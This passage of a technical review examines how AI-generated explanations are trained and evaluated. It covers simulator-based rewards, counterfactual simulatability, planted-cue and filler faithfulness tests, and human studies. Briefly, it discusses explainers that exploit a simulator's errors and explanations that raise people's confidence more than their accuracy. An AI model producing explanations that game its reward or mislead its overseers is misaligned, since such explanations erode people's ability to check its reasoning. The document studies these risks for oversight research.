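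Yang and colleagues trained the flow only on explanations from which a language model had inferred the actual decision. This could have taught it to favour that decision regardless of the explanation's content. To check, they had another model sort the unused explanations into bad ones and good ones that the language model had misread. The flow favoured the actual decision for about 80% of the good explanations and 5% of the bad ones, so its output depends on their content. In one example, a restaurant customer slips on an egg roll, and the explanation stresses how long the roll had been on the floor. The language model scored the right legal answer at 0.07, while the flow scored it at 0.93.

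The paper also offers a theorem about how close the flow's scores come to human ones. It assumes that the language models' scores are human scores plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_r, and that the flow starts from Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With n possible decisions and an error of ε in fitting the language models' scores, the bound is

distance from human scores ≤ ε + L × √n × |σ − σ_r|

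where L limits how much the flow can stretch differences in its starting noise. Gaussian noise averages out to zero, so the assumption excludes any bias that the language models share. If all three overrate confident explanations, the bound says nothing about the resulting error.

The bound also appears to be wrong as stated. If the flow fits perfectly (ε = 0) and σ equals σ_r, the bound is zero, which would mean that the flow recovers the human scores exactly. But a flow that fits perfectly reproduces its training data, which is the language models' scores, noise included. According to the paper, those scores are √n × σ_r away from the human ones. Both claims can be true only if the language models' scores had no noise.

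The evidence for using the flow therefore comes from the experiments. The table shows how often GPT-4o inferred the decision from explanations written by models trained in different ways. For the last column, the researchers hid any explicit statement of the decision.

| Task | Language models' scores as reward | Best other method | Flow | Flow, decision hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCraft II | 64.0% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 74.3% |
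| Professional exams (MMLU) | 70.3% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 75.4% |
| Maths problems (MathQA) | 69.4% | 76.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |

The flow clearly outperforms direct use of the language models' scores, but it beats the best alternative by only 2 to 4 points. Hiding the stated decision reduces performance only slightly, which suggests that simple leakage doesn't explain the results. However, a derivation can still reveal its conclusion.

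Yang and colleagues also asked 45 people to infer the answers to three maths problems each. People were right 89.2% of the time with the flow-trained explanations, against 63.5% and 59.1% with two strong alternatives. About 60% found the flow-trained explanations the most logical and the least demanding. These differences are large, but an explainer that solves more problems correctly would also produce them. Every method supplied an explanation, so the study didn't measure how well people would have done without one.

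### Rewarding the reader's decision

Shu and colleagues built their reward from decisions people had made. Readers judged whether a short social-media post was written by a person or by AI. The human posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT. GPT 5.4 produced the AI posts by summarizing each human post and then writing a new post from the summary. The explanations were short lists of hints, such as "Look for em dashes", and never stated a verdict.

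Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about whether posts were human or AI, with hints from three leading language models. They were right 51.3% of the time, little better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI ones.

The researchers then trained a simulator to predict these decisions. A frozen copy of Qwen 3.6 takes the post and the hints as input and produces a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small networks, or *probes*, each turn this list into a probability that a reader will answer "AI", and the simulator averages the five probabilities. On new posts it predicted 71.0% of decisions correctly, compared with 60.8% for a version given only the post, so the hints influence readers. Its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual decision (1 for "AI" and 0 for "human"), was 0.18. Lower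 is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

Shu and colleagues compare the 71.0% with a ceiling of 72.9%, the accuracy of predicting the majority decision for each post and set of hints. But each set had only about four decisions, and with exactly four, the majority would match about 69% of them even if every reader had tossed a coin. The ceiling therefore exaggerates how predictable readers are, which makes it surprising that the simulator came so close to it on new posts.

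If q is the simulator's probability that a reader will decide correctly, the reward for a set of hints is

reward = 1 + log q, with a minimum of −5

The reward is about −1.30 when q is 0.1, 0.31 when q is 0.5 and 0.89 when q is 0.9. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore increases the reward much more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, so the reward discourages hints that mislead readers badly. Training used GRPO with eight sets of hints per post and small penalties for length and for drifting from the original model.

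The researchers tested the trained explainer on 693 people, who made 7,455 decisions about new posts. Each person saw hints from only one of four explainers. The table gives estimated accuracy after adjusting for differences between people and between posts.

| Reward used to train the explainer | Human posts | AI posts | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated human decisions | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
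| Simulated decisions, learned from a language model's choices | 61.8% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Whether the explainer's own verdict was right | 61.0% | 48.1% | 54.6% |
| A language model's preferences between hints | 57.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% |

This is good evidence that human decisions make a better reward than the alternatives tested. Qwen was right 76.4% of the time when it made the same judgements, so a language model can't simply replace the readers. Hints that help readers who already recognise AI writing may not help other readers.

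For AI posts, the judge preferred hints associated with human writing 83.6% of the time. But this judge was a language model, so the experiment doesn't directly compare human ratings with human decisions. The experiment also had no group without hints, so although the trained hints did better than other hints, they may be no better than reading the post alone.

It is also unclear what readers learned from the hints, because a hint's wording can imply a verdict. For one AI post, the trained explainer cited "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "emotionally calibrated appeals", while the explainer trained on preferences cited emotional authenticity. In the original data, people recognised 65.3% of AI posts when the hints used words associated with AI writing and 37.3% when the hints used words associated with human writing. The reward doesn't distinguish between teaching readers what to look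 for and indirectly telling them the answer. Including a group that saw only the explainer's verdict would help separate the two. The model trained to give its own verdict was right 85.7% of the time, so readers who always trusted it would have been more accurate than everyone in the table.

As in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation, better decisions don't make these hints faithful.

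### Explanations the simulator hasn't seen

The simulator learned from hints written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, but it scored hints from a different model, whose writing kept changing during training. Its 71.0% accuracy applies to new posts with familiar kinds of hints, so it doesn't measure how well the simulator predicts reactions to hints that no reader has seen.

Training also tends to favour hints that the simulator overrates. Suppose eight sets of hints would each lead 60% of readers to the right decision, and the simulator's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 points. The set with the highest estimate will appear to help about 74% of readers, and training will reinforce it although it is no better than the others. Random errors like these may cancel out over many posts, but a consistent error, such as overestimating how much readers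 trust technical vocabulary, would push the explainer in the same direction every time.

Using five probes gives limited protection because they share the same training data and frozen Qwen model, and differ only in their starting weights and the order of their examples. They may therefore all make the same mistake about an unfamiliar hint. The explainer also started as a copy of that Qwen model, which might help it find wording that affects the simulator more than it affects people. The trial with 693 people rules out the possibility that all the gains came from exploiting the simulator's errors. Comparing the participants' accuracy with the simulator's predictions for the same hints would show how much of the reward reflected real gains in people's accuracy.

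The simulator also models readers as a fixed, average population, so it can't show whether a hint helps beginners but confuses experts. It also can't predict how people will change after reading hundreds of trained hints. For example, they might learn that "calibrated" usually means AI and stop examining the post.

The obvious remedy is to show people the new hints, add their decisions to the data and retrain the simulator, just as the prover-verifier game retrains its verifier. But collecting decisions from people is slow. Shu and colleagues needed four months to collect the first set.

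## How trained explanations are tested, and where the tests disagree

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's output, so they can't check an explanation against the truth. Every test measures a proxy instead, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that no gold-standard measure exists. Training makes this a bigger problem, because an explainer trained to score well on one proxy may be no better on the others.

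The planted-cue test comes closest to being an exception, since the experimenter knows that the professor's sentence changed the answer. But it only works on models that follow the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report in a post on the forum LessWrong that Claude Opus 4 showed signs of reliably ignoring such cues, and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test is still usable on some models, as cues changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers in Hase and Potts's experiments. But because it relies on models making mistakes, it will have less to measure as they improve.

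### Questions that an explanation doesn't settle

A more general test is whether an explanation lets someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed this into a test of written explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* and called it *counterfactual simulatability*. In one example, GPT-4 answers that a BLT (a bacon sandwich) is hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answers that it isn't hard to find there. The explanation is sensible, but it misleads the reader about how the model answers related questions.

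The test has four steps:

1. A language model reads the explanation and writes several related questions.
2. A person decides which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each one.
3. The researchers discard the questions for which it implies no answer.
4. They compare the implied answers with the model's real ones.

The main score is

precision = implied answers that match the model's / all implied answers

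Because the questions are new, an explanation can't score well just by repeating the original answer. The leakage-adjusted score was meant to correct for such repetition.

Step 3 is necessary because many questions can't be answered from an explanation alone. In their conference presentation, Chen and colleagues use the explanation "Humans do not consume meat". It implies that the model would answer no to "Do Muslims consume meat?", but it has no bearing on "Do Muslims consume juice?". A simulator forced to answer the juice question would have to rely on general knowledge, so its success or failure would not be evidence about the explanation.

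Discarding such questions favours narrow explanations. Suppose one explanation implies answers to eight of ten related questions and six of those answers are right, while another implies answers to only two and both are right. The second has higher precision (100% against 75%), but the first gives the reader four more correct predictions. Precision therefore needs to come with *coverage*, the share of questions that the explanation settles, which is 80% for the first and 20% for the second. Self-CTRL's rules against credit card hacking and suicide instructions are an example of high precision with low coverage.

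Chen and colleagues' second measure is *generality*, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions that an explanation settles. An explanation that settles only near-copies of one question scores low. Generality had almost no correlation with precision, so a test that reports only one of them gives little information about the other.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The drop is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy, because a defence of the wrong answer will often imply the opposite of what the model would normally answer. It doesn't show that precision can distinguish a fairly faithful explanation from a slightly better one.

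They also asked people how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, while the correlation between different people's plausibility ratings was 0.388. So noise in the ratings can't explain the lack of correlation with precision, and a reward based on plausibility would have done little to improve precision.

### What to compare the score with

Unlike precision, normalised simulatability gain subtracts what people could have predicted without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured gains of 11% to 37%, which correspond to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of extra accuracy.

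But "no explanation" is a weak baseline, because any sensible discussion of a patient's symptoms might help a simulator guess. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table gives the normalised gains.

| Target model's family | Its own explanations | Other families' explanations | Difference (points) |
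| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations produced a larger gain than other models' explanations in every family, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But the advantage is small. Other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain from self-explanations, so most of that gain seems to come from reasoning that several models share. Part of the difference could arise because models can see their own chain of thought when they explain. Gemma 3, the only family here without a chain of thought, had the smallest advantage.

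The judge in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by Hong and Roth, fits this pattern. For each of three target models, the better of the other two models' chains of thought came within 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points of the target's own.

A developer who sees a higher gain after training should check whether other models' explanations would produce the same gain. If so, the explainer may just have learned to discuss the case more thoroughly.

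The score also has a ceiling, because some models don't always answer the same question the same way. Mayne and colleagues sampled repeated answers from two models and calculated the gain of an ideal predictor that always guesses the most common answer. This ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The two models' measured gains were almost equal, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but Qwen's explanations achieved 46% of the possible gain and Gemma's 38%. Training that only makes a model's answers more consistent would raise the ceiling, which is a reason to measure it before and after training.

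### Which questions to ask

Mayne and colleagues paired similar real records from seven datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, breast cancer, income and moral dilemmas. Using real records avoids the strange sentences that come from inserting random words. Because the paired cases are similar, predicting the second answer depends less on what else the model knows.

Even with this careful method, the gain varied widely by subject. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations didn't help. The overall result therefore depends on which datasets were included.

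The choice of changes also affects which failures appear. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead every simulator when the second person differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the failures occur because the model has difficulty describing how it uses relevant facts, not because it is trying to hide social bias. That seems right for this dataset, though social values had a slight effect in moral dilemmas.

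Hong and Roth (2026) tested the effect of question choice in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* by keeping the explanations fixed and changing only the follow-up questions. Three language models wrote some of the follow-ups freely. The rest came from four *pragmatic perturbations*, which alter what a question assumes or implies. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted how GPT-4, presented as a "robot", would answer, first without its explanation and then with it.

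| Change to the question | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip a premise | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Replace a term | "Car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Change a quantity | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Add context | The possible pet is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Language model's choice | No fixed pattern | 53% | 53% |

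An evaluator who used only the last kind of question would conclude that explanations don't help people. Each of the first four rows covers just 100 questions, so the differences among them could easily be noise. In the first row, where a premise changed, people did worse than chance even with the explanation, so they must have had a consistently wrong idea of how GPT-4 handles hypothetical questions.

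Hong and Roth treat follow-up questions that produce larger gains as more informative tests of explanations. Choosing questions on that basis alone would be wrong because it selects for the cases in which explanations look most useful. An evaluator should choose the questions before seeing the gains.

### Weak simulators, strong simulators and people

Hong and Roth also gave the follow-up questions to two language models acting as judges. Chains of thought raised the weaker judge's accuracy by 30.2 points on average and the stronger judge's by 14.9. Explanations written after the answer raised accuracy by similar amounts, 31.5 and 15.6 points.

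The stronger judge had less room to improve, which may account for much of the difference. Normalising would correct for that, but it can't resolve every disagreement. The reports written by Karvonen and colleagues' trained models helped weak simulators but made strong ones worse, so even the direction of the effect can depend on the simulator.

On questions with added context, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation. That is below chance for a yes-or-no question, probably because the judge could decline to answer and refusals counted as wrong. If so, an explanation could also raise the score simply by making the judge guess more often.

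People gained far less than either judge. Their overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase in confidence may come from considering the question a second time, which the study can't rule out because it had no group that did so without an explanation. But if the explanations caused most of it, they made people much more confident and only slightly more accurate, which is a problem for anyone relying on explanations to oversee a model.

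Judging by the volunteers' notes, explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, but not when the question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. One volunteer read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and couldn't tell how the model would answer once the conditions changed. Explanations could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

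The judge was a poor substitute for these volunteers. Its yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Chen and colleagues had found a much closer match between GPT-4 and people, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.486, about the same as people's agreement with one another (0.504). GPT-3.5's agreement with people was only 0.339.

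The instructions may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' participants had to pass a qualifying exam and judged only what an explanation logically implied. Hong and Roth's volunteers could predict the robot's answer however they liked. A language model may stand in reasonably well for people who follow strict rules, but less well for ordinary readers.

### When a judge and a student disagree

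*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* scores explanations with a judge, which reads them while predicting the target's answers, and with a student, which trains on them but predicts without them. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of the target's answers that the judge or student matched exactly.

| Explanation | Llama, judge | Llama, student | Mistral, judge | Mistral, student |
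| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |

The two tests disagree most clearly about the influential sentence. For Mistral, they also disagree about which explanations are best, since students learned most from those written after the answer.

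Hong and Roth suggest that the judge measures immediate usefulness and the student measures whether a model can learn from an explanation. A simpler reason for part of the gap may be that the judge's prompt omits the Wikipedia passage the questions are about. A sentence copied from the passage therefore gives the judge new information, possibly including the answer to the next question, but adds nothing for the student, which already has the whole passage.

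A control experiment partly supports this. For Llama, a random sentence from the passage raised the judge's score by about 4.5 points, so some of the benefit comes from seeing any part of the passage. The influential sentence raised the score much more, but it may also have been more relevant to the follow-up question.

Chains of thought can also give the judge information from the missing passage. In one case, the judge had to predict the target's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it guessed 1890. With the target's reasoning, which mentioned that the passage described only an Office of Western Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the target would give no answer. It could have made this prediction from the new information about the passage, without learning anything about the target.

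Hong and Roth also calculated how closely the judge's gains tracked the students' gains for each type of explanation. The correlation was strongest for chains of thought and weak or negative for explanations based on influential words and sentences. But each correlation uses only about six points, from three target models and two closely related measures of accuracy, so the gains themselves are better evidence of the disagreement.

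The results also changed when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge. The gain from Llama's chains of thought fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points, and the gain from influential sentences fell from 16.9 to 3.9. Chains of thought still ranked first, so that finding is fairly robust, but the apparent value of influential sentences depended mostly on which model was the judge.

### Training for one test and taking another

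Sun and colleagues examined what happens when a model trains for one test and then takes the others. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with a single test, and trained the model either to imitate the best one or to prefer it to the worst. They did this with three small models on science and logic questions. Four of their tests interfere with the reasoning and measure how much the probability of the original answer falls:

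- *Early answering* cuts the reasoning short.
- *Adding a mistake* puts an error into one step and has the model continue from there.
- *Filler* replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as dots.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the first part and has the model continue.

In the first three, a large fall counts as a sign of faithfulness, because it suggests the answer depended on the reasoning. In the fourth, the answer should stay the same.

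Training for one of these tests improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, which is better than chance. However, training on the added-mistake test lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. For Llama on science questions, this training raised the added-mistake score from 0.097 to 0.191 but moved the paraphrasing score further from its ideal of zero, from −0.022 to −0.038. Sun and colleagues suggest that learning to react to changes in the reasoning can make a model react to harmless rewording too.

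Results were more consistent on a test that makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. Training for this test improved the other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, excluding one model's results on the logic questions. But the average improvements across all the tests were small, at 0.013 for imitation training and 0.020 for preference training.

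The tests can also disagree because they measure different properties. Suppose the model's reasoning in the temple-mound example is "the professor recommends B, so I choose B". If an experimenter replaces this reasoning with dots, the professor's sentence is still in the prompt, so the model will probably still choose B. The filler test would then score the reasoning as unfaithful, because the answer doesn't depend on it. But the reasoning accurately describes why the model chose B, so a simulator that read it would correctly predict that the model would choose A if the professor's sentence were removed.

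In their LessWrong post, Mayne and colleagues call these two properties *explanatory* and *causal* faithfulness. They expect causal faithfulness to become less common as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so they prefer to test explanatory faithfulness. Only explanatory faithfulness makes sense for an explanation that a model writes after answering.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) argues more broadly that no single metric is enough for every task. The thesis includes the experiment just described, so it isn't independent support, but the other disagreements in this section suggest the same conclusion.

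A related risk is using the same listener for training and testing. In Self-CTRL, the jury that supplied the reward scored explanation training and behaviour training almost equally. Only explanation training helped Gemini, which had no part in the reward, predict the model's behaviour. The jury and Gemini had different tasks, so this doesn't isolate the effect of reusing a listener. A cleaner experiment would score the same explanations with the training simulator and with several unfamiliar ones. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test, and their improvements persisted across three different monitors.

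### Checks for a trained explainer

Suppose a developer has trained the temple-mound model to explain itself and wants to know whether its explanations have improved. These results suggest several checks:

- **Unfamiliar simulators.** Use at least one simulator that played no part in training and one that is stronger than the training simulator. Changing the judge cut the gain from influential sentences by more than three-quarters.
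- **Equal information.** Give the simulator everything the target model saw, apart from the change under test. Otherwise an explanation can earn credit for supplying a missing passage.
- **Other models' explanations.** Compare the trained explanations with ones from a different model that chose the same answer, since these provided at least 88% of the gain in Mayne and colleagues' comparison.
- **Several kinds of question.** Choose them in advance and report each kind separately. An average would have hidden the gap between 6.0% on moral dilemmas and 42.8% on diabetes.
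- **Open questions.** Report how many questions the explanations settle as well as how often the implied answers are right, so that narrow explanations don't look better than they are.
- **Both kinds of error.** With planted cues, count false reports of influence as well as missed ones, for example with Phi-CCT. For other questions, report how often explanations mislead every simulator. This happened in about 6–9% of cases even for leading models, although random variation in their answers may account for some of it.
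- **Changes in the model.** Run the original and trained models several times on the same questions. If the trained model has stopped following professors or now answers more consistently, it may be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to its explanations.
- **A second type of test.** Train a student on the explanations, or interfere with the reasoning if the model writes it before answering. A disagreement may reveal an artefact, as with the missing passage, or a real difference in what the tests measure.
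- **People.** If the explanations are for people, measure their accuracy and confidence with and without them, and include a group that simply answers twice. Without that group, a developer can't tell how much of a rise in confidence like the one from 3.21 to 4.38 comes from the explanations.
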